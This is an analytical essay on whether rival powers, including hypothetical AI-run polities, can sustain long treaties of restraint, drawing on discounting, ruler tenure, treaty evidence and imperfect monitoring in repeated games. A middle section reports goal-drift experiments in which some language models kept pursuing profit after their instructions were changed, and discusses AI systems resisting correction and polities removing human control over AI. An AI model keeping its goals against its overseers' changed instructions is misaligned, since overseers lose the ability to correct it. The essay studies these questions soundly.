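A falling discount rate need not make a power abandon its plans. Halevy proved that decision-makers who update their beliefs on the evidence will stick to their plans if and only if their pure time preference is constant, whatever path the hazard follows. A polity that survives a century learns that its hazard is probably low, but it had already allowed for this possibility when it made its plan.

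Uncertainty about the right rate of time preference is different, because surviving a century gives no evidence about that rate. Halevy, crediting Azfar, notes that Weitzman's framework leads to inconsistent choices when the discount rate is unknown. An official who restarted the Treasury's schedule in 2060 would apply 3.5% to years that the present schedule discounts at 3.0%, and might reject a project planned today.

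Elections can produce a similar inconsistency. In *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler 2024), parties alternate in office and value money more when they control how the government spends it. Each government therefore multiplies all future payoffs by an extra factor β, between 0 and 1, on top of the usual δ for each period. It wants later governments to show restraint but prefers not to start with itself. The bias is stronger (β is lower) when governments change more often and the parties disagree more about spending.

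In the game of restraint and breach, such a government maintains restraint only if β is at least 1/δ − 1. At δ = 0.9 almost any β is enough, but at δ = 0.6 it must be at least 0.67. Harstad and Kessler derive nearly the same requirement for environmental treaties without an outside enforcer. Unless β exceeds 1/δ − 1, no threat of later punishment can deter a breach.

A milder bias can make treaties stronger, because a government that cannot bind its successors at home may be able to do so through a treaty. Suppose emissions do ten times as much harm at home as in any other country, δ is 0.9, and a breach makes the treaty collapse only half the time. Their formulas imply that no treaty in which members take full account of the harm to one another would be self-enforcing among governments with consistent preferences. With β = 0.8, such a treaty would be self-enforcing with eight members. These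 governments would lose more if the treaty collapsed, because they would also lose their means of binding their successors.

Harstad and Kessler expect more countries to join a treaty if its obligations begin later, because the present government bears some of the burden when restraint starts at once. A government might likewise be more willing to sign a space ban if it takes effect after the next election.

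The benefit depends on each country wanting its own successors to hold back even if nobody else does. This is plausible for pollution at home but less so for asteroids, which a country may lose to a rival if it holds back alone. Where the benefit exists, a polity with stable rulers and values would have less reason to join a treaty. In Harstad and Kessler's model, governments that can bind their successors without a treaty form binding coalitions of at most three countries, the same limit as for governments with no bias.

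## Whether a polity run by AI would be patient

The case for expecting AI-run polities to be patient is that AI could lower most of the rates that add up to a power's effective discount rate. It has five premises:

1. AI decision-makers need not age or die.
2. Engineers can store an AI's goals and copy them without error.
3. If some copies drift, the polity can reset them or let the other copies outvote them.
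4. Rulers therefore do not give way to successors with other aims.
5. AI has no built-in preference for the present.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the fullest defence of the first four in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

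### Rulers who need not die

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have destabilised governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. They cite Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Software does not age, and copies in many places protect it from accidents and assassins, as Assadi also points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin training a close imitation of himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

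Ageing may matter less than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. A ruler with a 20% chance of losing office each year can expect to last five years, and one who can expect to last nine still has a yearly chance of about 11%. Most of the danger to such a ruler comes from other people. A coup needs soldiers and police who join it or let it happen, and AI systems that shared the regime's goal would do neither. Replacing a ruler's supporters with AI might therefore do more for stability than making the ruler immortal.

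Today's AI systems could last indefinitely, but companies replace them within months, and each replacement is a kind of succession. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, gives an idea of how much a replacement can change. The researchers had 16 models choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later, then calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

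| Model line | Implied yearly rate, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 11.4% (3.5), 6.9% (4), 6.8% (4.5) |
| Claude Opus | 7.5% (4.1), 5.3% (4.5) |
| Gemini Pro | 7.4% (1.5), 5.4% (2.5), 11.3% (3 Preview) |
| GPT | 6.7% (4o), 4.1% (4.1), 4.9% (5) |

The discount rate doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor. For a power with these rates whose rivals need a year to respond, δ would fall from 0.95 to 0.89, just below the 0.9 needed when a lone breach yields 21. The models were choosing for someone else, so the rates may not be a good guide to how they would govern. But nobody seems to have aimed for a particular rate, and the next version could differ again.

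A polity could avoid such successions by keeping one model for centuries, or by designing each new model to have the old one's goals. Keeping an old model would be safe only if rivals did not become a threat by upgrading theirs.

### Copying a goal and keeping it

Computers can correct errors in stored data by keeping several copies and taking the most common value of each bit. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Finnveden and colleagues point out that more efficient codes exist, and that copies in distant places would survive any local disaster.

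The institution could store a whole mind as well as a written rule. It could then start up its original AI and ask it about a case that its founders never considered, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's writers about new technologies. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

Exact copying preserves whatever goals the system has, including any that its designers did not intend. If a polity's AI had learned restraint only for situations like those in its training, every copy would be liable to abandon restraint in the same new situation. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has yet solved the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend, though they think it is solvable with enough time and investment.

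Error correction also doesn't prevent learning from changing an AI's goals. A governing AI has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are stored in a separate component, learning might not affect them. But human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that if an AI's goals are similar, new experience could occasionally shift them. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. An AI that had promised not to claim asteroids would have to decide whether surveying one, or placing a factory next to it, counted as a claim.

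The proposed remedy is to keep the institution stable even if individual systems drift. For an important decision, the institution would start fresh copies of the original AI, brief them in different ways and let them discuss the answer. It would often reset systems that do routine work to a well-tested state. Systems that need a long memory would work under supervisors that had learned less and so had less chance to drift.

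Majority votes would deal with random drift. If each of 11 judges has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have is about 0.03%. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that some persuasive argument changes all 11 in the same way. The total risk is then about 1%, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 1%. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that redundancy removes only uncorrelated errors. An institution that feared correlated errors could keep its AI away from troubling arguments, and in the extreme case could halt philosophy and technological progress.

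Experiments with language models suggest a weakness in the resets. Arike and colleagues found in a *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift that every agent they tested tended to drift more in long tasks that required it to adapt while under pressure to abandon its goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Each model ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions instead. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

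Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across all the settings. A reset copy in a government would be in a similar position, because it would have to learn about the world from records its predecessors wrote. Briefing several copies in different ways would help only if some of the briefings came from sources that had not drifted. However, the tested models are no longer the latest, and the effect varied a great deal in a simulated emergency room.

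Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. They consistently kept pursuing profit when Menon and colleagues changed their instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps. The people who changed the instructions would not want this persistence, though a treaty partner might.

### Time preference without evolution

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson gives an evolutionary reason for human impatience. A child shares only half of a parent's genes, so evolution favours parents who value a benefit to a child a generation from now about half as much as the same benefit to themselves today. With generations of 25 to 30 years, this implies a discount rate of 2.3% to 2.8% a year. A commenter replied that ageing explains more of the impatience, since there is little point in saving for a self who will be old. Neither reason applies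 to an AI, which does not age or have children who share half its genes.

That does not make an AI patient, since its designers could give it a short time horizon, and a language model could pick up impatience from human writing. Hanson himself writes in *Long Views Are Coming* that "even immortals can prioritize the short run".

Measurements of language models' patience so far differ so widely that it would be unwise to use any of them as the δ of a future government. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave small language models a standard questionnaire about smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than human controls. Under the hyperbolic formula 1/(1+kt), with t in days, a payoff a year away would keep about 40% to 60% of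 its value for the models and 17% for the humans. The interest rates in *EconEvals* imply that it would keep 89% to 96%.

A discount rate also means little if a model's choices are inconsistent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. In some cases they set a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they mainly studied, still chose the larger sum in about half of those cases, depending largely on the order of the options. Frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 made coherent choices at least 95% of the time. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the tested models did not respond to delays and rewards in the regular way that discounting requires. *EconEvals* found much more consistency, especially in newer models, and changing the user's name hardly affected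 the implied discount rates. Larger models, at least, seem to have fairly coherent preferences in simple choices about money.

But these preferences are easy to change. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt described a future-oriented decision-maker. Models that handled such prompts correctly also favoured later rewards when deciding as themselves. Rios-Sialer and colleagues made the odds of a long-term answer from Qwen3-4B about 3.4 times higher without altering the prompt, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity.

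The founders of an AI-run polity might therefore be able to choose its time preference, which no human government can do. But anyone who later gained access to the system could change that preference.

### People who can overrule the AI

If people can overrule or reprogram the AI, the chance that they will change their minds adds to the polity's effective discount rate. Suppose the rate would otherwise be 0.1% a year, governments change at a rate of 20% a year, and one new government in four gives the AI entirely different aims. Those changes in aims add 5 percentage points, which brings the effective rate to 5.1%.

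Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be stable except against sources of change it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. That may well be the best kind to build, but its values would still change when its voters' values did. Removing human control would end this source of drift, but people could then no longer correct an AI that had the wrong goals from the start. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that resist drift may resist correction.

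### Rivals

The strongest claims in *AGI and Lock-in* concern a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution has no outside enemies, except possibly alien civilizations, and can watch everyone who might threaten it. It can also use slow and expensive methods to keep its AI loyal, because it can ban any AI that would outcompete its own. Powers that need to agree on mutual restraint have none of these advantages, because none of them is dominant enough to impose it. The arguments about copying and resetting goals still apply to them, but the argument that nothing from outside would disrupt them does not. They could lose a war, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years.

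If rivals pose a 1% yearly risk of conquest, a polity's effective discount rate cannot fall below 1%, however well it preserves its goals. At that rate, δ is 0.99 if rivals can respond within a year but 0.14 if they need 200 years, which is too low to sustain even the basic bargain.

MacAskill describes two ways stability might survive among several powers. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, each power could hold its share indefinitely. Powers could also make a treaty under which all their military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, provided that each could inspect the others' systems. That AI would enforce the treaty, so the treaty would not depend on the powers' patience.

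He also argues that a regime does not have to start out permanently stable. A world government that was very likely to last 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing ten stages, which take 10,230 years, is 60%. That equals an average hazard of 0.005% a year, low enough for a 10,000-year moratorium. But his example is a world government, and a power with rivals would also have to stop them from interrupting the process.

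In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that any one power with stable values will take over and impose its will forever. He expects competition to continue and eventually to favour patience. Investments have long earned returns well above the rate of economic growth, so an organisation that reinvested everything would own a growing share of the world. If returns exceeded growth by two percentage points a year, its share would be about seven times larger after a century. Hanson thinks today's organisations can manage modest plans over a few years but mostly fail at longer ones. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he predicts that organisations that learn to plan over long periods will come to dominate.

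Assadi is less confident that competition leads to outcomes people would choose. Farming spread because farmers could feed more people per acre and so tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. AI systems that people can copy and modify might evolve much faster. In space, colonists who used resources for other purposes might gradually lose out to those who used them only to expand.

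Hanson and Assadi both describe selection for growth, which may require patience but does not reward restraint. A power willing to reinvest for a thousand years might see an early claim on the asteroids as its best investment. Long horizons also make a lasting disadvantage more dangerous. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson notes that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can expect to survive the year but is less likely to stay profitable for decades. If restraint lowered a power's growth by half a percentage point a year, after 500 years that power would be 8% of the size of a rival that started out equal and had not held back. Restraint can survive such selection only if punishment makes powers that break it grow more slowly than those that keep it.

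Assadi writes that a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could stop competition from deciding the outcome. Without a world government or a strong defensive advantage, the powers would need an agreement that also limited how far each could redesign its AI for faster growth. Patience would help the powers keep that agreement, but their patience would also depend on the agreement, because once one power began such a redesign, the others would have to copy it or fall behind, and the new systems might be less patient.

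## Rulers' time horizons and cooperation between states

If patience sustains restraint, rulers who expect to stay in power for decades should cooperate more with other states than rulers who expect to leave soon. Human history offers a partial test, because some rulers last months and others most of their lives, but the results are mixed. Autocrats with long horizons seem more willing to sign some treaties, yet rulers whom nobody can remove get into more military disputes than rulers who must face an election.

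### States that outlive their rulers

A treaty can bind a state for a century, but the ruler who decides whether to keep it may leave office within a few years. If that ruler cares only about what happens in office, the final year is the last round of the game, even though the state has no last round.

In *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, Conconi and Sahuguet modelled two countries that last forever and play a Prisoner's Dilemma through their rulers. The rulers have limited terms, which end at different times in the two countries. In the model, full cooperation is possible only if rulers can stand for re-election.

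The payoffs used so far show why. Suppose each ruler serves two periods, cannot stand again and cares only about payoffs in office, and that the two countries change rulers in alternate periods. In every period, one of the two rulers is then about to leave. That ruler breaches, because the punishment will fall on a successor. At best, such rulers can take turns breaching. Each shows restraint in its first period, while the other country's departing ruler breaches, and then breaches in its own last period. Each gets 0 and then 5, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual restraint.

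Now suppose terms last one period and a ruler can serve any number of them. Voters re-elect a ruler who keeps restraint with probability p, and always dismiss one who breaches. Restraint is worth 3/(1−pδ) to the ruler and a breach is worth 5, so the ruler keeps restraint if

pδ ≥ 0.4.

If voters always re-elect a ruler who shows restraint, a discount factor δ of 0.4 is enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 0.5 for a ruler who stays in office regardless. The threshold is lower because a ruler dismissed after a breach gets nothing, while a permanent ruler still receives a payoff of 1 in every later period. But if the probability p of re-election after restraint is below 0.8, the permanent ruler is the more reliable partner, because the elected ruler is too likely to lose office anyway.

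Conconi and Sahuguet (2009) find that re-election can make cooperation easier to sustain between rulers with renewable terms than between rulers who live forever. This advantage depends on how people vote. If voters judge mainly by recent performance, rulers may collude to get each other re-elected at the expense of cooperation that would serve both countries better. Term limits may help in that case.

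### Punishing the ruler instead of the country

A ruler might fear losing office after a breach for reasons other than elections. Governments often say that their quarrel is with a foreign leader and not with the people, and McGillivray and Smith turn this into a strategy in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*. Each ruler shows restraint unless one of the two current rulers has breached while the other side was showing restraint. Both sides then breach until a successor replaces the offender, after which restraint resumes.

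This gives the offender's own citizens a reason to act. If they keep the offender, they get 1 in every period, and if they install someone else, they get 3. Suppose a change of ruler costs them K, which is small where they can vote and large where they would have to rebel. They replace the offender if

K ≤ 2δ/(1−δ).

Citizens would accept a loss of up to 18 to restore cooperation when δ = 0.9, and up to 198 when δ = 0.99. More patient citizens will therefore tolerate far more upheaval.

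The ruler foresees this. In the model, rulers care about their country's payoffs even after they leave, but also get an extra benefit Ψ in each period in office. Restraint is worth (3+Ψ)/(1−δ). A breach is worth 5 + Ψ now and 3 in every later period, when a successor is in charge. The ruler keeps restraint if

δ ≥ 2/(2+Ψ).

If office is worth 10 a period, the critical discount factor is about 0.17. Punishing the ruler works better than grim trigger whenever Ψ, the value of office per period, exceeds 2, the difference between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual breach. McGillivray and Smith think most politicians easily meet that condition.

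If changing rulers lowers citizens' payoff by less than 2, they would like their ruler to breach, take the gain and then be dismissed. The ruler refuses because breaching would mean losing office. Citizens might offer compensation, but a dismissed ruler could not make them pay it, and other states would stop cooperating if they expected such deals.

The punishment also avoids a weakness of grim trigger, which both sides would prefer to abandon once it has started. McGillivray and Smith regard the threat as renegotiation-proof because the victim can expect restraint from the offender's successor and gains nothing by forgiving the offender.

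These results hold only if both countries can remove their rulers. If either ruler is too hard to remove, the critical discount factor goes back to 0.5, because both sides must show restraint and the secure ruler does not risk losing office. Quarrels with such a ruler can also last until the ruler leaves office. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died eight years later, they quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, although few expected Jordan's policies to change much.

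### A ruler that nobody can replace

An AI system that governed permanently would be in Hussein's position without the prospect of his death. It could easily sustain restraint in the basic game, since a δ of 0.99 is far above the required 0.5. Security in office matters more when the temptation is large and punishment is slow. If a lone breach yields 21, a ruler whom nobody can remove needs a δ of 0.9, while one who can lose an office worth 10 a period needs only 0.64. The long-lived polity whose rivals take 200 years to respond has a δ of 0.82, so it would keep restraint only if its citizens could dismiss the ruler.

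If a breach happened, perhaps by accident, other powers could not wait for a new ruler. They would need some way to forgive the current one, such as the period of penance in Farrell and Maskin's equilibrium.

An AI might also not care who holds office if it wants only to see its goals pursued and knows that an identical copy would replace it. Then Ψ is 0 and the critical discount factor is 1, so the threat of dismissal would not deter it at any ordinary level of patience. A polity led by such an AI could breach, retire the copy responsible, ask for a fresh start and later do the same again. Other powers would have to punish the whole polity or insist on a successor with different goals. The AI would have reason to fear such a successor only if someone inside the polity could install one.

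Copying goals exactly, which could give an AI-run polity its long horizon, would therefore weaken one of the ways other powers hold rulers to agreements. People who can overrule an AI, by contrast, raise the polity's effective discount rate because they may change its aims, but they also give other powers someone to appeal to when the AI breaks its word. Whether they help depends on whether they would use their power to end breaches or to start them.

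### Military disputes

Military disputes are a closer comparison than trade for a ban on weapons or space claims. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015) models peace as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each country could gain by attacking first. In the model, attacking doesn't affect whether a leader stays in office if the leader is an autocrat, who always stays, or a democrat in a final permitted term, who always leaves. Both therefore need the same minimum discount factor, δ, to keep the peace. A leader who can win another term can keep it with a lower δ.

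They compared this with a record of disputes in 177 countries from 1816 to 2001. The figures below are estimates of the chance that two countries have a militarized dispute in a given year, adjusted for distance, alliances, common borders and military strength. Militarized disputes range from threats of force to war.

| Pair of countries | Yearly chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
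| An autocracy and a democracy | 0.63% |
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in the first of two permitted terms | 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a last permitted term | 0.53% |

Pairs of autocracies have disputes at almost the same rate as pairs of democracies with a departing leader. An autocrat can usually hope to rule for longer than a president in a final term, so the autocracies should have fewer disputes if the length of a ruler's time horizon were the main influence. The similar rates fit the idea that rulers behave better when they can lose office for a breach, and give little support to the idea that expecting to stay in power improves their behavior.

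Autocracies and democracies differ in many other ways, so the comparison between leaders' first and last terms is more informative. It involves the same kind of state, and the rate more than doubles from the first to the last. Leaders in their last term have also been in office longer, but that is unlikely to explain the increase, since democratic leaders generally start fewer disputes the longer they are in office.

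This last finding comes from Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, who studied 178 states from 1840 to 2014, month by month, with 156,514 observations in all. New leaders of democracies and of other states began disputes at similar rates. The rates then moved apart. Their coefficients imply these changes in the odds of starting a dispute between a leader's first month and tenth year:

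| | Any dispute | A dispute that turns violent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of non-democracies | up 43% | up 68% |
| Leaders of democracies | down 26% | down 43% |

Valenzuela Correa and Smith argue that long-serving autocrats start more disputes because losing one has become less dangerous for them. Over the years an autocrat learns which supporters to trust and replaces the rest. Those who remain expect to keep their privileges, so they stay loyal even after a failure abroad. Saddam Hussein had been in power for ten years when he invaded Kuwait, and he survived the defeat. Anthony Eden resigned after the Suez Crisis, which came about 18 months into his time as prime minister. In their model everyone looks only one period ahead, so the result does not depend on patience.

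This pattern may not hold for rulers who last for centuries. The fitted curve for non-democracies peaks after about 11 years, and after 20 years the odds are only about 19% higher than at the start. Few rulers last long enough to show what happens later. The study also compares different rulers, so some of the increase could arise because autocrats who survive for a decade were already more inclined to start conflicts, although the pattern persists in comparisons within countries.

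Long tenure may also make disputes easier to settle. Valenzuela Correa and Smith cite a formal model by Bradley Smith and William Spaniel in which this happens because the other side has had time to learn what an established leader wants. The goals of a ruler with a record of several centuries would presumably be even easier to infer, provided they had not changed.

The risk these studies identify is that a secure ruler can fail and stay in power. An AI-run polity whose police and soldiers could not rebel would have that security from the start. Whether it started disputes would depend on its goals and on what other powers could do to it, because its own people could do very little.

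### Treaties

The evidence that rulers' long horizons help states cooperate comes mostly from economic treaties. A bilateral investment treaty commits a government to protect the property of the other country's investors, usually by letting them take complaints to an international tribunal. Chen and Ye (2020), in *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation*, studied which pairs of countries signed such treaties between 1971 and 2009. Autocratic governments that expected to rule for a long time were more likely to sign.

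Their explanation resembles the logic of δ. A treaty brings in investment over many years but prevents the government from seizing assets in an emergency. An autocrat who fears a coup may need those assets to survive, and if he is overthrown he will not benefit from the later investment. Chen and Ye point to Egypt and Sudan, neighbouring autocracies that attracted similar amounts of foreign investment. By 2008 Egypt had signed 33 of these treaties with capital-exporting countries of the Global North, and Sudan had signed five.

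Tax treaties show a similar pattern. Among 118 poorer countries, autocrats with longer horizons were more likely to sign agreements that prevent double taxation, especially with much richer partners, though the effect on the content of the agreements is unclear. Daniel Blake's *Thinking Ahead* (2013) found that governments with longer horizons tended to keep more freedom of action in their investment treaties, since they expected to be in office when the restrictions took effect. A patient government may therefore be more willing to sign a treaty but more demanding about its terms.

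Rulers who expect to stay in power may be more willing to sign treaties, but treaties may also help them stay in power. Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff found in *Cooperative Autocracies* that investment treaties help leaders keep office, and help autocrats more than democrats. Investors already trust most democracies to respect property, so a treaty changes little there. In an autocracy, a treaty can reassure investors a great deal, and the resulting investment gives the ruler money and business opportunities to share with powerful supporters. Simply comparing tenure with the number of treaties would therefore overestimate the effect of long horizons.

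Short horizons can also encourage governments to sign treaties, as in Harstad and Kessler's model of treaties that bind a government's successors. The two results are compatible, since an autocrat may break an investment treaty to survive this year, while an elected government may sign an environmental treaty to restrict its opponents after the next election. Together, though, they mean that no general rule connects tenure with willingness to sign.

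Investment treaties are also very different from mutual restraint between rivals. Investors who suffer a breach can claim compensation through a tribunal, an outside enforcer that powers in space would lack. And a government that keeps its side while others cheat loses some investment at worst, whereas a power that disarmed alone, or let a rival take the asteroids, might lose its security.

### Promises that governments expect to break

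Signing a treaty is also different from keeping it. Arias and colleagues note that up to 2010 the average autocrat had faced less than one claim under an investment treaty, compared with almost three for democracies. They take this as a sign that autocracies comply at least as well. But many claims are frivolous, and investors may have had less to sue over in countries where they had invested less.

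Other treaties give clearer cases of empty promises. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor mention that the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol without a politically workable plan for the required emission cuts, and that Russia belongs to 11 of 18 global human rights treaties and openly violates them. If long-lived rulers signed more treaties only because they were better at ignoring them, the treaty evidence would not show that they cooperate more.

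Hafner-Burton and colleagues surveyed 95 American policy professionals, including former members of Congress and senior trade officials, with an average of 22 years' experience. Participants became significantly less willing to join a trade agreement when they learned that their own country had a 50% chance of breaking it later. A formal mechanism for punishing violators made no difference to this reluctance. The reluctance was strongest among participants who were most patient in a separate measure of their willingness to wait for larger rewards, although the researchers present this link as tentative.

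*Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment with 509 university students and 92 American policy professionals. Participants chose how many countries to invite to trade talks, knowing that a larger group would cover more trade but make bargaining harder and might weaken the agreement. Patient participants preferred larger groups. Participants also decided whether to ratify an agreement, which for some included a mechanism for punishing violators. The mechanism made them more willing to ratify, but skill at anticipating other people's moves had twice as large an effect. The policy professionals showed similar patterns to the students, though their sample was much smaller.

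These experiments measure patience directly, which studies of tenure cannot do. But they record what people say they would prefer, and all the professionals were from one country. In the ratification question, joining was also more beneficial when others joined too. This is closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the answers provide little evidence about whether patient people would resist a strong temptation to breach.

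The reluctance to make false promises is probably the more useful finding for long agreements. If patient governments avoid commitments they might break, other states can trust their commitments more, but they may also sign fewer agreements. An AI-run polity with the same caution could refuse to join a 10,000-year moratorium because it was unsure that its successors would keep it, but it might accept a renewable 50-year one.

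## How well breaches must be detected

Nobody can punish a government or its ruler for a breach that nobody has noticed. The folk theorems described so far assume perfect monitoring, in which every power sees everything the others do. Powers scattered across the solar system would see less. Under public monitoring, all the powers see the same imperfect signal, such as the reports of a joint inspectorate. Under private monitoring, each has only its own signal, such as what its spies tell it. In Wolitzky's example, everyone in a market sees the price, which depends on total output and chance, but each firm may see only its own sales.

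### An alarm that sometimes rings by mistake

Suppose A and B can both hear an alarm that may ring at the end of each period. The detection rate β is the chance that it rings if one of them has breached, and the false-alarm rate α is the chance that it rings if neither has. They have no other way to tell what happened, because the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are now averages, and random variation hides the difference in any single period. A period is still the shortest time in which a power can detect a breach and respond, but a breach may now go undetected for many periods.

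Under grim trigger, both keep restraint until the alarm first rings and then breach for ever. If v is A's average payoff from restraint, then

v = 3(1−δ) + δ[(1−α)v + α].

A gets 3 now. After that, restraint continues with probability 1−α, and otherwise A gets 1 for ever. If A breaches once instead, it gets

5(1−δ) + δ[(1−β)v + β].

Restraint is at least as good as a breach when

δ ≥ 1/(1+β−2α).

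A perfect alarm (β = 1, α = 0) gives the familiar critical discount factor of 0.5. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the critical factor is 0.68 if the alarm detects half of all breaches and 0.93 if it detects 10%. If it detects only 2%, no δ below 1 is enough.

The alarm must therefore be more than twice as likely to ring after a breach as without one, and patience cannot make up for an alarm that fails this test. A larger temptation raises the threshold, from twice to ten times as likely if a lone breach yields 21 instead of 5. Without false alarms, any detection rate above zero is enough if the powers are patient enough, though a rate of 1% would require a δ of about 0.99.

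Even where grim trigger deters breaches, it gives patient powers low average payoffs. With α = 0.01, a false alarm occurs about once in 100 periods and ends restraint for good. If β is 0.5, the average payoff is about 2.7 at δ = 0.95, 2.0 at δ = 0.99 and 1.2 at δ = 0.999. The most patient powers do worst because they give the most weight to the endless mutual breach that follows a false alarm.

A milder punishment avoids most of this loss. In a strategy that Wolitzky calls tolerant grim trigger, the powers use a public lottery after each alarm to decide whether to carry on or to breach for ever. The best lottery has the smallest chance of breakdown that still deters a breach. At δ = 0.99 this is about 2% per alarm. Applied to the running game, Wolitzky's method gives an average payoff of

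3 − 2/(β/α − 1),

which is about 2.96 when β/α is 50. No other equilibrium in which both powers always act alike can do better.

δ does not appear in this formula. A more patient power needs a smaller chance of breakdown to deter it, but a breakdown also costs it more, and the two effects cancel exactly. Better alarms do help, and reducing false alarms usually helps most. Cutting α from 1% to 0.1% raises the payoff to 2.996, whereas raising β from 50% to 100% raises it only to 2.98.

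Powers that dislike lotteries can breach for a fixed number of periods after each alarm and then return to restraint. Three periods are enough here, and the average payoff is about 2.94 at δ = 0.99.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

In these equilibria neither power ever breaches, so both know that every alarm is false. They must respond to alarms anyway, because otherwise neither would be deterred from breaching.

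Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, found the same pattern in a model of cartels. The firms agree to limit output and watch the market price, which falls if someone overproduces but also if demand happens to be weak. When the price drops below an agreed trigger, they all return to competitive output for a fixed time and then resume the cartel. These recurrent price wars are part of how a successful cartel works in the model, although economists had usually taken them as evidence that attempts to form a cartel kept failing. Likewise, if a space agreement broke down for three years and then resumed, an observer could not conclude that anyone had cheated.

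Green and Porter also note that the best cartel of this kind restricts output less than a monopoly would. With a weaker restriction, each firm gains less by cheating, so price wars can be rarer or shorter. Powers that cannot detect breaches reliably might similarly allow each other a few small claims to make a large breach less tempting.

When powers can monitor each other perfectly, checking more often and responding faster has the same effect as greater patience. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) proved that this equivalence fails when monitoring is imperfect. A lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation. But once the interest rate is low, shortening the time for which actions are fixed, or reporting information sooner, reduces them.

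Delay helps because it lets the powers combine evidence. Suppose an inspectorate reports only every second period, and the powers respond only if the alarm rang in both. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the chance of two false alarms is 1 in 10,000, and a breach in one of the periods raises the chance of two alarms to 1 in 200. To deter a breach, such a rare punishment must reduce each power's total payoff by about 408. That takes more than 200 periods of mutual breach, so δ must be at least about 0.995. But honest powers are punished so seldom that their average payoff rises from 2.96 to 2.98. The inspectorate must keep the first result secret until the second period ends, because a power that knew the alarm had not rung in the first period could safely breach in the second.

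The kind of evidence matters too. Wolitzky's lectures compare rare signals that suggest a breach with rare signals that suggest compliance. If the powers act very often, signals of a breach can still sustain cooperation, because the powers can respond to each one when it comes. With signals of compliance, they would have to punish when no signal arrives. If a certificate of compliance arrives in 1% of periods under restraint and in 0.5% after a breach, the chance of receiving no certificate is 99% under restraint and 99.5% after a breach. The ratio between those chances is far below the two-to-one ratio that deterrence requires. AI-run polities able to respond within seconds would gain little from their speed if their only evidence were rare signals of compliance.

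### Knowing who did it

A shared alarm wastes value because it sounds the same whether A or B commits the breach, so the only possible response hurts both. Making A compensate B after each alarm would give A a reason for restraint, but it would also give B a reason to set off the alarm.

This changes if the evidence indicates who committed the breach. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proved a folk theorem for public signals. Its central condition is that a breach by one player never produces the same signal probabilities as a breach by another. Players can then take value from the likely offender and give it to the others instead of destroying it.

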